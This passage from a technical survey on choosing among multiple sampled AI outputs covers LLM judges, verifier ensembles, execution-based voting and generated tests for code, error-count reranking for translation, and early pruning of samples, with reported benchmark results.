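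The main theoretical weakness is the assumption that verifiers make mistakes independently. Verifiers that share a bias agree too often, so the method overrates them. A later section covers how often panels of judges share errors. Compute is a more immediate obstacle, since more than 30 models have to score every candidate. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore trained a small model of about 400 million parameters to reproduce Weaver's scores. On GPQA it kept about 98% of Weaver's performance and cut the compute for scoring 100 answers by about 97%, from 35.35 to 1.01 exaFLOPs (billions of billions of operations). They trained it on 80% of the benchmark's questions and tested it on the rest, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would transfer to a different kind of question.

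### Scoring the reasoning from the answer

A verifier can also work in the opposite direction, by starting from the answer and measuring how well the reasoning fits it. Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, trained a second model to reproduce the reasoning of a first model, given the question and the final answer. To score a candidate, the system takes the probability that this inverse model assigns to the candidate's reasoning, averaged over its tokens on a logarithmic scale:

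score = (1 ÷ number of tokens) × log q(reasoning | question, answer).

This takes a single pass through the model and generates no new text.

When trained only on correct solutions, the inverse model tended to ignore the answer because the reasoning is so much longer. Korman therefore added a second training goal, which requires that in groups of samples with both right and wrong answers, the average score of the correct solutions exceed that of the wrong ones by a set margin.

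Korman tested the method with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, on GSM8K and on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines four given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The comparison used 32 samples per problem and included only problems with both correct and wrong samples. The results depended on whether correct samples were in the minority.

| Problems | Inverse model | Majority voting | Random choice |
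|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, correct samples in the minority (1,387) | 92.9% | 38.8% | 19.6% |
| Countdown, correct samples in the majority (2,096) | 99.5% | 99.1% | 81.6% |
| GSM8K, correct samples in the minority (141) | 38.3% | 19.3% | 21.7% |
| GSM8K, correct samples in the majority (331) | 92.7% | 99.7% | 84.8% |

Compared with voting, the inverse model solved about 27 more GSM8K problems where the correct answer was in the minority and about 23 fewer where it was in the majority, so the overall difference was within the noise. A selector that can overrule wrong majorities can also overrule right ones, which are more common on easy problems.

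The Countdown result is much stronger, but a short program could check those answers perfectly by evaluating the expression. Korman notes that a Countdown answer reveals more about its solution than a GSM8K answer, which is a single number. The method has not yet shown a clear overall gain on a task where a program can't check answers this way.

### Why a judge that looks good on average can choose badly

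Open-ended requests have no final answer to label or count, so the usual selector is an LLM judge. The simplest kind reads one candidate at a time and scores it, often out of 10 or 100. Developers commonly test such a judge by checking how well its scores correlate with human ratings across many responses. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that this test can be misleading.

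The study used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chat models' responses. For each prompt, GPT-5 scored four responses from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference ratings, which many developers would accept, but choosing the top-scoring response captured only 21.0% of the gain that a perfect selector would achieve over a random choice. GPT-5 picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

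The correlation reflects both how well the judge tells easy prompts from hard ones and how well it ranks responses to the same prompt. Some prompts get good responses from every model and others get poor ones, and a judge that tracks this difference will agree with the reference ratings overall. But a selector only compares responses to the same prompt, so it gains nothing from knowing which prompts are easy. In this data, differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference ratings. When Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from both the scores and the ratings, the correlation fell to 0.27.

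Ties made the problem worse. The judge used only about 20 different scores and gave equal scores to 67% of pairs of responses to the same prompt. When several responses tie for the top score, one of them is chosen at random. If four responses have true quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and the judge gives them all the same score, the expected quality of the submitted response is 0.74, compared with 0.90 for the best response.

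Rescaling the scores can't repair this, because a correction that keeps them in the same order leaves the choice unchanged, even if it makes them match the reference ratings more closely. Landesberg tried this on five judges, and their overall correlations rose by 23% on average while the captured gain stayed almost the same.

The choice of test data can also make a judge look better than it is. Including a deliberately poor response to each prompt raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at telling apart responses of similar quality.

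Stronger judges did better. On a smaller set of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 had a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and recovered 69.4% of the possible gain, while Llama 3.3 70B had a correlation of 0.23 and recovered 18.6%. Landesberg estimates that recovering half the possible gain in this setting requires a within-prompt correlation of about 0.42.

The main experiment compared responses from different models and system prompts, whereas best-of-N sampling usually draws all its samples from one model. A pilot closer to that setup, with four samples from one model and GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, recovered just 2.2%. The pilot had only 24 prompts, so the exact figure is unreliable, but samples from a single model may well be harder to tell apart.

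### Comparing candidates in pairs

One remedy for ties is to show the judge two responses and ask which is better. The judge then has to look for a difference, even between responses that it would have scored equally. Landesberg tested this on 7,000 pairs with the same GPT-5 judge:

| Method | Pairs tied | Recovery, best of two |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 61.2% |

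In 3,662 of these pairs, the separate scores were equal although the reference ratings differed. When the judge compared the responses directly, it gave a verdict on nearly all of these pairs, and 78.5% of those verdicts were right. The judge could tell many of these responses apart even though it had scored them equally. Both recovery figures are somewhat inflated because the set included 500 easy pairs in which one response was deliberately poor.

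Choosing among more than two candidates takes a tournament. In a round-robin, the judge compares every pair and the system submits the candidate with the most wins. This takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 6 for four candidates and 19,900 for 200, so Zhao and colleagues scored all their candidates first and held a tournament only among the finalists.

In Landesberg's follow-up, pairwise judging lost its advantage when used in tournaments. In a full round-robin among four responses per prompt, GPT-4.1-mini recovered 12.3% of the gain, compared with 26.2% when it scored each response separately. GPT-5 recovered 68.6%, compared with 79.8%. The tournaments also used at least twice as many tokens. These tests covered only 100 and 40 prompts, but they are reason to doubt that the best-of-two result carries over to larger pools.

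Another way to break ties is to score each response several times and average the scores, as Zhao and colleagues did with their 50 verdicts. Averaging five scores from Landesberg's judge reduced ties for first place from 99% of prompts to 29% and raised the share of correct choices from 48.4% to 51.4%. Rescoring only the top two candidates when they were close gave most of that improvement with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

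### From a pair to a pool

Research agents are harder to judge. They search the web, call tools over many steps and write a long report, so a serious mistake may take up one line of a very long record. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark by copying good agent runs and planting one specific flaw in each copy, such as a made-up citation or a search that dropped one of the user's conditions. Two human annotators checked each flaw. The judge passes if it scores the original higher than the flawed copy.

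None of the 14 judges was reliable. The best overall results were 45.7% for flaws in reasoning, 54.5% for flaws in tool use and 47.5% for flaws in the final report. Equal scores count as failures, so results below 50% may often reflect missed flaws rather than a preference for the flawed version.

GPT-5.4's accuracy as a judge rose from 37.1% to 55.7% when it scored individual reasoning steps instead of the whole record. However, some flaws, such as drifting from the user's question, were easier to catch when the judge read the whole text.

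*Time to REFLECT* also tested selection from a pool, in which the judge had to score the original above four to seven flawed versions at once. Accuracy was lower than with single pairs, and it fell most when the judge compared complete records of the agents' steps. It fell less for final reports, which are shorter and easier to compare.

Some drop is unavoidable. A judge that picked the good candidate over each flawed version 90% of the time would pick it over five of them at once only 59% of the time if its errors were independent. The test is also harder than ordinary sampling in one respect, because each pool contains only one good candidate, however many flawed ones there are. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, drawing more samples also produced more correct solutions, and the checker needed to recognise only one of them.

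## The case for running code without a test suite

A judge reads a program and estimates whether it works, but a computer can also run the program, even when nobody knows the right output. Given the same input, correct programs should produce the same output, while programs with unrelated bugs seldom do. Majority voting can therefore work on outputs, whereas a vote on the text would fail because two correct programs rarely share the same text.

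A language model can write the inputs for comparing the outputs of candidate programs. If it also writes the expected outputs, every program passes or fails each test, but some of the expected outputs may be wrong.

### Clustering programs by what they do

AlphaCode, a system for competitive programming that DeepMind announced in 2022, brought this kind of selection to wide attention. Contest problems come with a few example tests, and AlphaCode combined these with agreement among its samples:

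1. Draw a very large number of programs, up to a million for one problem.
2. Run each program on the example tests and discard those that fail. This removed about 99% of the samples.
3. Use a separately trained model to write new inputs, without expected outputs.
4. Run the surviving programs on these inputs and put programs with identical outputs in the same cluster.
5. Submit one program from each of the largest clusters, up to ten in total.

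Thousands of programs could remain even after the filter. Clustering ensured that the ten submissions covered ten different behaviours, with the most common first.

Later that year, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, showed how to select programs without even the example tests. Their method, CodeT, uses one model to write both the programs and the tests:

1. Sample 100 programs from the problem description, with any examples removed.
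2. Give the model the same description, an empty function body and the start of a test, so that it continues by writing tests. Do this 100 times and keep up to five tests from each continuation.
3. Run every program on every test, and group the programs that pass exactly the same tests.
4. Score each group as (number of programs) × (number of tests they pass).
5. Submit any program from the group with the highest score.

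Chen and colleagues call this dual execution agreement, because a group needs support from both the programs and the tests. In one example, the task is to write a function that checks whether every number in a list is below a threshold. A group of 30 programs that got the boundary wrong passed 226 tests, while a group of 61 correct programs passed 218. Counting passed tests alone would select a wrong program. CodeT multiplies the number of programs by the number of tests passed, so the correct group scores 61 × 218 = 13,298 and the wrong one scores 30 × 226 = 6,780.

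The CodeT paper also replicates AlphaCode's clustering step, which ranks groups by size alone. The table shows accuracy with 100 samples from code-davinci-002, an early code model from OpenAI. HumanEval and MBPP are sets of short Python problems.

| Selector | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 47.0% | 58.1% |
| Largest cluster | 55.1% | 62.0% |
| CodeT | 65.8% | 67.7% |
| Perfect selector (coverage) | 92.1% | 84.5% |

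CodeT recovered 42% of the oracle gap on HumanEval and 36% on MBPP. The gains were much smaller on hard problems. On CodeContests, a set of competition tasks, coverage was 13.9% with 1,000 samples, and CodeT raised accuracy from 0.7% to 2.1%.

The method assumes that wrong programs differ from one another, but that assumption is often wrong. With a weaker OpenAI model, 53 of the 164 HumanEval problems had a correct program outside the top group. Chen and colleagues attributed about 80% of these cases to the model misunderstanding the problem. In one of the others, the description asked for the "sum" of the first and last values in a list. Four programs added everything from the first value to the last, and only three added just the two values, so the wrong group won.

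### Partial credit

Clustering by exact match treats two programs as entirely different if they disagree on a single edge case. Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, study a softer rule that they call Functional Majority Voting. It runs every candidate on the same K inputs and drops any that crashes, times out or returns badly formatted output. It then scores each remaining program i by how often its outputs match those of the others:

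score(i) = Σ over other programs j, Σ over inputs k, of [output of i on k = output of j on k],

where the bracket is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The program with the highest score wins. This is minimum Bayes risk selection with the number of matching outputs as the measure of similarity, and an earlier method called MBR-Exec applied the same principle to code.

Suppose the task is to return the median of a list, and a model writes five programs. Program A is correct. B doesn't sort the list, and C removes duplicates first. D and E both return the upper of the two middle values when the list has an even length.

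| Program | [9, 1, 5] | [1, 4, 4] | [1, 2, 3, 4] | Exact-match cluster size | Partial-credit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 5 | 4 | 2.5 | 1 | 8 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 5 |
| D | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 7 |

Exact-match clustering picks D or E, because they form the only cluster with more than one program. Partial credit picks A, which matches each of the other four programs on two inputs. D matches E on all three inputs and A on two, but B and C on only one each. A, the correct program, wins under partial credit because the other programs' mistakes fall on different inputs.

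Partial credit can still fail if enough programs share the same mistake. If a third program made the same mistake as D and E, A and the wrong programs would tie at 10 points, and with a fourth, the wrong programs would win 13 to 12.

Launer and colleagues tested Functional Majority Voting on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming tasks, with 64 samples per problem. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, it raised average accuracy from 30.8% for a single sample to 41.2%. Coverage was 48.9%, so voting recovered about 57% of the gap between a single sample and a perfect selector. On a version of the model that reasons before answering, a rival method called GenCluster raised accuracy from 37.7% to 52.7%. GenCluster groups programs by behaviour, then holds a tournament between the groups with an LLM judge. Functional Majority Voting did about as well or better without calling a judge.

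These results depend on good inputs. Launer and colleagues used the benchmark's own test inputs and withheld only the expected outputs, to study the voting rule separately. In practice, a system would usually have to write its own inputs.

### Crashes and the quality of inputs

Dropping every program that crashes is sensible when all the inputs are valid, as the benchmark's are. But a language model may write an input that the task was not meant to allow. For example, the median of an empty list is undefined, so a correct program may well raise an exception on it. If every candidate does so, a rule that discards crashing programs leaves none to choose from.

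Jiang, Yi and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Voting*, keep these programs and use the exceptions as evidence. For each input, their system records the program's output, the type of exception it raised, or the fact that it timed out. The full list of results is the program's fingerprint, and programs with identical fingerprints form a cluster. The system picks the largest cluster whose programs ran without errors on every input. If there is no such cluster, it picks the largest one overall. It then submits the shortest program in that cluster. (Launer and colleagues also compare their rule with a method called Semantic Voting, but that one measures the similarity of the programs' text.)

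Jiang and colleagues compared selectors in 18 settings, using three Gemini models at three levels of reasoning on two benchmarks, with 50 samples per problem. The benchmarks were HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests to HumanEval and MBPP because the original tests let some wrong programs through. In each setting, the best execution-based selector scored 19 to 52 percentage points higher than a vote that discards every crashing program.

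That margin exaggerates the benefit, because the vote was an unusually weak baseline. On HumanEval+, the vote scored between 43.9% and 77.4%, while submitting the first candidate with valid syntax scored between 90.9% and 97.0%. Compared with that first candidate, Semantic Voting ranged from 1.9 points worse to 1.8 points better across the 18 settings. The models solved nearly all the problems on one attempt, so selectors had little room to improve on that. The experiment shows how much a strict rule about crashes can lower scores, but it gives little evidence that the fingerprints improve on a single sample.

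Its more useful finding concerns the inputs. Jiang and colleagues used the same 100 programs per problem throughout and changed only the source of the inputs. They tested three selection rules on each set of inputs: Semantic Voting, MBR-Exec and a vote weighted by how often each program ran without errors. The table gives the range across the three rules for Gemini 3 Flash at medium reasoning on HumanEval+.

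| Source of the inputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model lists kinds of input, then writes examples of each | 96.5–97.9% |
| Model writes inputs directly | 94.4–95.8% |
| Random values of the right type | 88.7–89.4% |
| Examples in the problem description | 85.9–86.6% |

Changing the inputs moved accuracy by up to 11.3 points, while changing the rule moved it by at most 1.4. No rule can separate programs that produce identical outputs, as A, D and E would in the median example without the even-length list.

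A few well-chosen inputs brought accuracy close to its peak. In a separate run with Gemini 3 Flash, accuracy was 95.1% with five inputs, 96.3% with ten and 97.0% with 30, after which it stopped rising. Running the programs also took less time than writing them. The model took 90 to 700 seconds to write 50 programs, and running them on 50 inputs took 10 to 30 seconds on a local machine.

### When the generated tests are wrong

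Tests with expected outputs can distinguish programs that inputs alone cannot, because each expected output adds another guess at the right answer. But correct programs fail wrong tests, so any wrong test that a faulty program passes favors that program over the correct ones. CodeT calls such tests "toxic".

*B4* (Chen, Liu et al., 2024) illustrates the problem with a function that should return the sum of two numbers. The model has written four programs and five tests, and the last two tests expect the wrong output.

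| Program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 (wrong) | Test 5 (wrong) | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | 3 |
| 2 (correct) | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | 3 |
| 3 | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass | 4 |
| 4 | fail | fail | pass | pass | fail | 2 |

Counting passes selects program 3, which is wrong. CodeT selects correctly because it gives programs 1 and 2 a score of 2 × 3 = 6 and program 3 a score of 1 × 4 = 4. But multiplying the two counts is only a rule of thumb. If the model had written just one correct program, that program would have scored 3 against program 3's 4, and CodeT would have selected the wrong one.

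B4 replaces the product with a calculation based on Bayes' rule. It treats each group as a hypothesis that its programs are correct, that the tests they pass are right, and that all other programs and tests are wrong. It then estimates how probable the observed passes and failures would be if the hypothesis were true. Suppose a group contains n of the N programs and passes m of the M tests. The programs outside the group pass a out of A attempts at the supposedly right tests and c out of C attempts at the supposedly wrong ones. The score is

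B(a + 1, A − a + 1) × B(c + 1, C − c + β) × B(n + α, N − n + 1) × B(m + α, M − m + 1),

where B is the Beta function, which for whole numbers equals (x − 1)!(y − 1)! ÷ (x + y − 1)!. The name B4 comes from the four Beta functions.

The settings α and β express prior beliefs. A large α favours groups with many programs and tests. A large β reflects the belief that wrong programs rarely pass wrong tests, since both would have to make the same mistake. Chen and colleagues checked this belief on HumanEval with five models and found that, for most problems, wrong programs passed wrong tests at a rate close to zero. The rate at which they passed right tests varied widely.

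With both settings at 10, programs 1 and 2 score about ten times as high as program 3. If programs 1 and 2 are correct, their passes and failures follow automatically, and only the other two programs' ten results are left to chance. If program 3 is correct, 15 results are left to chance. The method can still fail when correct programs are scarce. If only one program in the example were correct, B4 at these settings would also choose program 3.

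On real programs and tests, the average improvement over the strongest existing rule was up to 12%, and it reached 50% in the hardest cases, where few programs were correct. These gains are relative, so a rise from 10% to 15% accuracy would count as a 50% gain.

B4 simplifies the calculation by assuming that programs in the same group are either all correct or all wrong. *When Exact Inference Changes Code Selection* (Cai, 2026) calculates the exact probability that each program is correct under the same model. Under the default settings, the exact calculation never changed the selected program in 2,421 comparisons on one archive of test results or 4,035 on another. A more precise calculation therefore offers little, and any improvement has to come from better prior beliefs or better tests.

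### Weighting tests by their consistency

Another remedy is to give each test its own weight. This seems circular, because judging a test requires knowing which programs are correct. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACES*, get around this by checking each test against the others:

1. Set one test aside and rank the programs by how many of the other tests they pass.
2. Form every pair of one program that passes the set-aside test and one that fails it.
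3. Find the share of pairs in which the passing program ranks higher, counting ties as half.
4. Repeat for every test, and give each one the weight max(0, share − ½) × p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of programs that pass it.
5. Submit the program whose passed tests have the highest total weight.

A test that contradicts the ranking from the others has a share below one half and gets no weight. Sun and colleagues prove that, on average,

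share − ½ = [π(1 − π) ÷ p(1 − p)] × (R − ½) × δ.

Here π is the fraction of programs that are correct, and R is the probability that the other tests rank a correct program above a wrong one. The method needs to estimate δ, which is how much more likely a correct program is to pass the test than a wrong one. Multiplying by p(1 − p) cancels the denominator, so the weight is roughly proportional to δ if R is above one half.

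That condition fails in the four-program example, where the helpful and misleading tests exactly balance. Programs 3 and 4 pass test 4, which is wrong. On the other tests, program 3 ties with the two correct programs and program 4 ranks below them, so the share is ¼ and test 4 rightly gets no weight. But test 1, which is right, also has a share of ¼, because program 3 passes every other test. Only tests 2 and 5 keep any weight, and program 3 passes both and wins.

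A second version of ACES repeatedly updates the weights and the ranking together, so a test that loses its weight at first can regain it later. On 52 MBPP problems whose tests were on average unhelpful or misleading, this version chose a correct program for 16, compared with nine for the formula above.

Sun and colleagues compared the selectors on programs and tests from GPT-3.5 Turbo, with about 200 programs and 500 tests per problem.

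| Selector | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 68.4% | 58.8% | 66.8% |
| MBR-Exec | 73.0% | 62.1% | 70.8% |
| CodeT | 78.1% | 67.9% | 71.9% |
| Most tests passed | 80.5% | 69.5% | 68.6% |
| ACES, single calculation | 82.9% | 71.3% | 71.2% |
| ACES, repeated updates | 84.2% | 74.4% | 72.4% |

The version with repeated updates did best on all three benchmarks, though it beat CodeT by only half a point on MBPP. Sun and colleagues used different settings for it on different benchmarks, which may have helped it. The ranking of the simpler rules varied across benchmarks. Counting passed tests beat CodeT on HumanEval but lost to it on MBPP.

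### Where the remaining accuracy goes

Weighting the tests can help only if their results contain enough information to separate right programs from wrong ones. Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026), in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, measured how often this is true. They asked whether many attempts by a small model could replace one attempt by a large model, so that people could run capable models on their own computers. In one experiment, a compressed 7-billion-parameter model wrote 50 programs per problem, and CodeT selected among them using generated tests. On four coding benchmarks, the accuracy of the selected programs ranged from 3.2 points below to 0.9 points above that of a single answer from a 32-billion-parameter model.

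They then drew up to 500 programs per problem from the uncompressed 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and divided the failures into three kinds:

- The model never wrote a correct program.
- A correct program existed, but a wrong one had passed and failed exactly the same tests, so the results could not tell them apart.
- The results did separate the correct program from the wrong ones, but the selection rule chose badly.

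The boundary between the last two is the accuracy of a perfect selector that sees only which tests each program passed. The table compares it with CodeT and with coverage. BigCodeBench is a set of tasks that involve many software libraries.

| Benchmark | CodeT | Best possible from the same test results | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 77.5% | 84.2% | 90.7% |
| HumanEval+ | 84.1% | 88.5% | 93.9% |
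| LiveCodeBench | 26.3% | 34.0% | 42.9% |
| BigCodeBench | 54.7% | 61.7% | 80.3% |

On MBPP+, a better selection rule could add at most 6.7 points, and better tests could add another 6.5. On LiveCodeBench, the figures are 7.7 and 8.9 points, but the model wrote no correct program for 57% of the tasks. On BigCodeBench, the tests limit a selector most, leaving a gap of 18.6 points, compared with 7.0 for the selection rule. The gains from a better selection rule are upper bounds, since a real selector would have to recognise the right pattern of results without knowing which programs were correct.

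Using a stronger model to write the tests does not always improve accuracy much. In the original CodeT experiments, accuracy on MBPP rose from 34.4% to 50.3% when code-davinci-002 wrote the tests for InCoder, a much weaker model. But when Galanti and colleagues replaced a 7-billion-parameter test writer with a 32-billion-parameter one, CodeT's accuracy changed by only 0.5 points on MBPP+ and 1.2 points on HumanEval+.

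The two results may differ because the tests had different faults. InCoder's tests were often wrong, and a stronger model corrected that. Galanti and colleagues think the main fault in their own tests was that the tests never exercised the behaviour that would have exposed some of the wrong programs. More tests of the same kind would leave those programs undetected.

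## The case for filtering and pruning

Weak signals tend to be better for identifying bad candidates than for picking the best one. Landesberg's judge captured only about a fifth of the possible gain when picking the best of four responses, but a judge that weak may still spot a clearly broken response. A system can use such a signal to discard candidates and leave the final choice to a vote, a stronger judge or a more expensive test.

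A filter can throw out the correct answer, and no later step can bring it back. Suppose a filter keeps 90% of correct candidates. If only one sample is correct, the filter loses it 10% of the time. If three are correct and the rejections are independent, it loses all three only 0.1% of the time (0.1³). But if all three share an unusual step that triggers a rejection, the filter can reject them together, and the risk rises towards 10%. Three independent filters in a row that each keep 90% would lose a lone correct candidate about 27% of the time. Filtering is therefore safest on problems that the model solves fairly often, and riskiest on hard ones where a large N produces a single correct answer.

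### Hard filters

A hard filter rejects any candidate with a disqualifying defect, such as an empty answer or a program that doesn't compile. It rarely rejects a candidate by mistake, so its value depends mostly on how many candidates have the defect.

*Recursive Agentic Reasoning* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro returned nothing on 51.2% of the questions in HLE, a set of very hard expert-written questions, because it spent its whole 16,000-token budget on hidden reasoning. A method that samples several answers cut the share of empty results to 32.2%. If failures were independent, two attempts would both come back empty on only about 26% of questions, so the failures probably cluster on the same ones. Qwen3.6-plus never ran out of tokens, and it gained least from the extra samples. Some of the improvement that people credit to voting may therefore come from having an answer to submit.

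Compilation is a similar check for code. *Rethinking Neural Decompilation* (Mächtle, Sriram and colleagues, 2026) studied models that reconstruct source code from a compiled program, drawing 100 candidates for each of 1,000 functions from real C projects. When the model worked from raw assembly code, at least one candidate compiled for only 428 functions. For the other 572, every candidate failed to compile, so a system could decline to answer instead of submitting a broken program.

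The compile check was much less useful for identifying the right program. With a cleaner input format, 774 functions had a candidate that compiled. For those functions, a majority vote among the compiling candidates was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 69.5% for a random choice. A selector based on how the programs behaved when run reached 86.3%.

Syntax checks do even less for models that rarely make syntax errors. In *Pareto Optimal Code Generation*, Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues (2026) found that a syntax check removed 1.30% of Python programs on average, and PyLint, which looks for likely mistakes without running the code, removed 2.62%. Their reward model already ranked most of the programs with syntax errors near the bottom, so removing them barely changed which program came first.

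### Filtering before an expensive check

The same study measured a two-stage design called staged verification. A fast filter first removes obvious failures, and a reward model then ranks the survivors. The aim is to avoid running a full test suite on every candidate, which is slow when there are hundreds.

Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B generated 128 programs per problem. The reward model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on pairs of programs, one correct and one wrong. The table gives the results on CodeContests, where accuracy is the chance that the top-ranked of 64 randomly chosen candidates is correct.

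| Filter before the reward model | Accuracy | Programs per second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3% | 23 |
| Syntax check | 6.6% | 25 |
| First test | 16.9% | 58 |
| First ten tests | 18.1% | 66 |
| Full test suite on every program, no reward model | 20.7% | 3 |

Across three benchmarks and two sizes of reward model, filtering with ten tests was on average 11.64 times faster than using the full suite and 8.26% less accurate in relative terms (a fall from 50% to 46% would count as 8%).

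Filtering raised accuracy because the reward model overrated programs with small bugs. In Python, "/" and "//" divide differently, but a program with the wrong one looks almost identical to a correct program. A single test can expose the bug. Random subsets of the tests worked about as well as any others, which suggests that most wrong programs fail on many inputs.

But these filters used real tests, as AlphaCode's did. With only syntax checks and PyLint, the gains were close to zero. The reward model also added little once the tests had run. Ten tests followed by a simple vote scored 17.1% on CodeContests, one point below the reward model, and 92.5% on HumanEval, where the reward model scored 90.1%. For tasks without tests, the study mainly shows that it is worth finding some check that depends on what a program does.

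### Counting errors

A selector can count each candidate's defects and prefer the candidate with the fewest, rather than reject every candidate that has one. An established version of this in translation is Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM, in which professional translators mark each faulty passage and grade its severity. In the scheme that *Learning from others' mistakes* (2024) describes, a passage that is not a translation at all adds 25 points, a major error 5, a minor error 1 and a minor punctuation error 0.1. The selector picks the translation with the lowest total. Language models can now do the marking, which makes the method cheap enough to use on many candidates.

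A candidate with fewer detected errors is better, on average, if the errors are about equally serious and the checker is equally likely to find each of them. Even then, a checker that misses most errors gives a noisy ranking. Suppose it finds each error independently with probability 20%, and one translation has one error while another has three. It finds no errors in either translation 41% of the time. Choosing the translation with fewer detected errors, and breaking ties at random, picks the better one 65% of the time.

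Real checkers perform at about that level. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) tested two ways of prompting a language model to mark errors in translations. The two methods found 19.9% and 22.2% of the errors in the reference annotations, and picked the better of two translations 60.7% and 63.0% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. They found about 40% of the severe errors, roughly twice their rate for all errors.

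That suggests using the signal to set aside the worst translations. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tried this on English translations of Pali texts, using a language model's overall quality score rather than an error count. Reviewing the 10% of translations with the worst scores caught 81.6% of those in which a panel of language models had found major errors. On a set the author labelled by hand, the same rule caught only 47.3%. The scores still ranked the bad translations below the others in most comparisons, but the lower figure better indicates how well the method agrees with a human reader.

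Error counts are misleading when one error outweighs all the others. *Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation* (2025) notes that a nonsensical translation may receive a single major error, while a readable one gives the checker more opportunities to list faults. With the weights above, a nonsensical translation with one major error loses 5 points and a good one with six minor slips loses 6, so the nonsensical one ranks higher. The paper adds a "critical" category with a weight of 100 to prevent this. It also warns that a failed response from the checker, with no errors listed, looks the same as a perfect score.

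Short candidates have a similar advantage because they contain less to flag. *Unify word-level and span-level tasks* (2023) gives a formula that corrects for length:

score = 1 − (minor errors + 5 × major errors + 10 × critical errors) ÷ number of tokens.

A 50-token translation with two minor errors then scores 0.96, and a 10-token translation with one minor error scores 0.90. But dividing by length doesn't penalize missing content. A translation that leaves out half the source and renders the rest perfectly still scores 1, unless the checker also looks for omissions. *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (2026) adds a separate category for omissions. An evasive answer to a question has the same advantage, since a reviewer finds few errors in an answer that makes no definite claims.

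Another problem with counting compiler messages is that one missing bracket can produce dozens, while a program that calculates the wrong thing may produce none. If the program has to run as submitted, any compile error is fatal, so the count doesn't matter. The count is more useful when someone will repair the program afterwards, though it still measures the repair work only roughly.

### Fewest flags or a clean verdict

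*Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared counting flaws with requiring a clean result. Small models generated four answers to each mathematics problem, and a stronger model checked one solution for each distinct answer. The checker listed the facts each solution used and the conditions it needed, flagged any that did not match the problem, and then judged the solution sound or flawed.

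The main rule accepted a candidate only if the verdict was sound and nothing was flagged. If no candidate qualified, the system kept the majority answer. An alternative rule chose the candidate with the fewest flags. The table shows the improvement over majority voting in percentage points. JEEBench is a set of questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam.

| Rule | GSM8K | MATH | JEEBench |
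|---|---|---|---|
| Clean verdict required | +5.0 | +5.9 | +3.5 |
| Fewest flags | +3.0 | +3.6 | +2.8 |

Counting flags beat voting on all three benchmarks. It did worse than the clean-verdict rule because it could choose a candidate even when the checker had found every solution flawed. One flag against two is weak evidence, and the majority answer was often a better choice in those cases. Allowing a candidate with a sound verdict to have one flag made no difference, since sound verdicts almost never came with flags.

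The clean-verdict rule also rejected many correct answers on hard problems. Correct candidates passed 86.7% of the time on GSM8K, 60.8% on MATH and 25.0% on JEEBench, while wrong candidates passed at most 5.2% of the time. Having several correct samples did not help, because the checker read only one solution per distinct answer, and rejecting it rejected every sample with that answer. Checking one solution per answer saves compute but gives up the redundancy that makes a 0.1% loss possible. Falling back to the majority answer limits the damage, except where the correct answer was in the minority.

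### Pruning unfinished samples

Pruning stops weak samples while the model is still writing them, so the same compute can produce more samples or a faster answer. Filtering finished answers doesn't save any generation compute.

*Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) uses a reward model to prune responses during generation. The method starts far more responses than would fit in one GPU's memory if all of them ran to completion. Whenever memory is nearly full, the reward model scores the partial responses, and the system stops a fixed fraction with the lowest scores. This repeats until the survivors are complete, and the system submits the one with the highest score. On a single GPU, the method reached the same reward score as ordinary best-of-N on 16 to 32 GPUs, in a similar time.

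The method depends on early scores predicting final ones. In one example with 1,000 responses, Sun and colleagues calculated that a perfectly chosen cut-off after 256 tokens would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens without losing the best response. But nobody knows the right cut-off in advance, and most reward models are trained on complete responses. The results also measure how well the method finds responses that the reward model scores highly, not whether those responses are correct.

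Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, cut the pool to a single sample very early in generation. Their method, self-truncation best-of-N, generates all the samples until no two are identical, then continues for 20 more tokens. At each of these 20 steps, it summarises the model's internal activations for each sample as one number and finds the sample whose number is closest to the others'. It then completes the sample that was closest most often and stops the rest. In one example, it chooses after 38 tokens of a 359-token answer.

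With ten or more samples, this reduced peak memory use (not counting the model itself) by over 90% and roughly halved the waiting time. Accuracy was close to that of full best-of-N, but slightly lower on MATH. The experiments mostly used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and fairly short answers. Keeping only one sample also means picking a winner again, on very little evidence. Today's reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before they answer, so the first few dozen may be much less useful for predicting the result.

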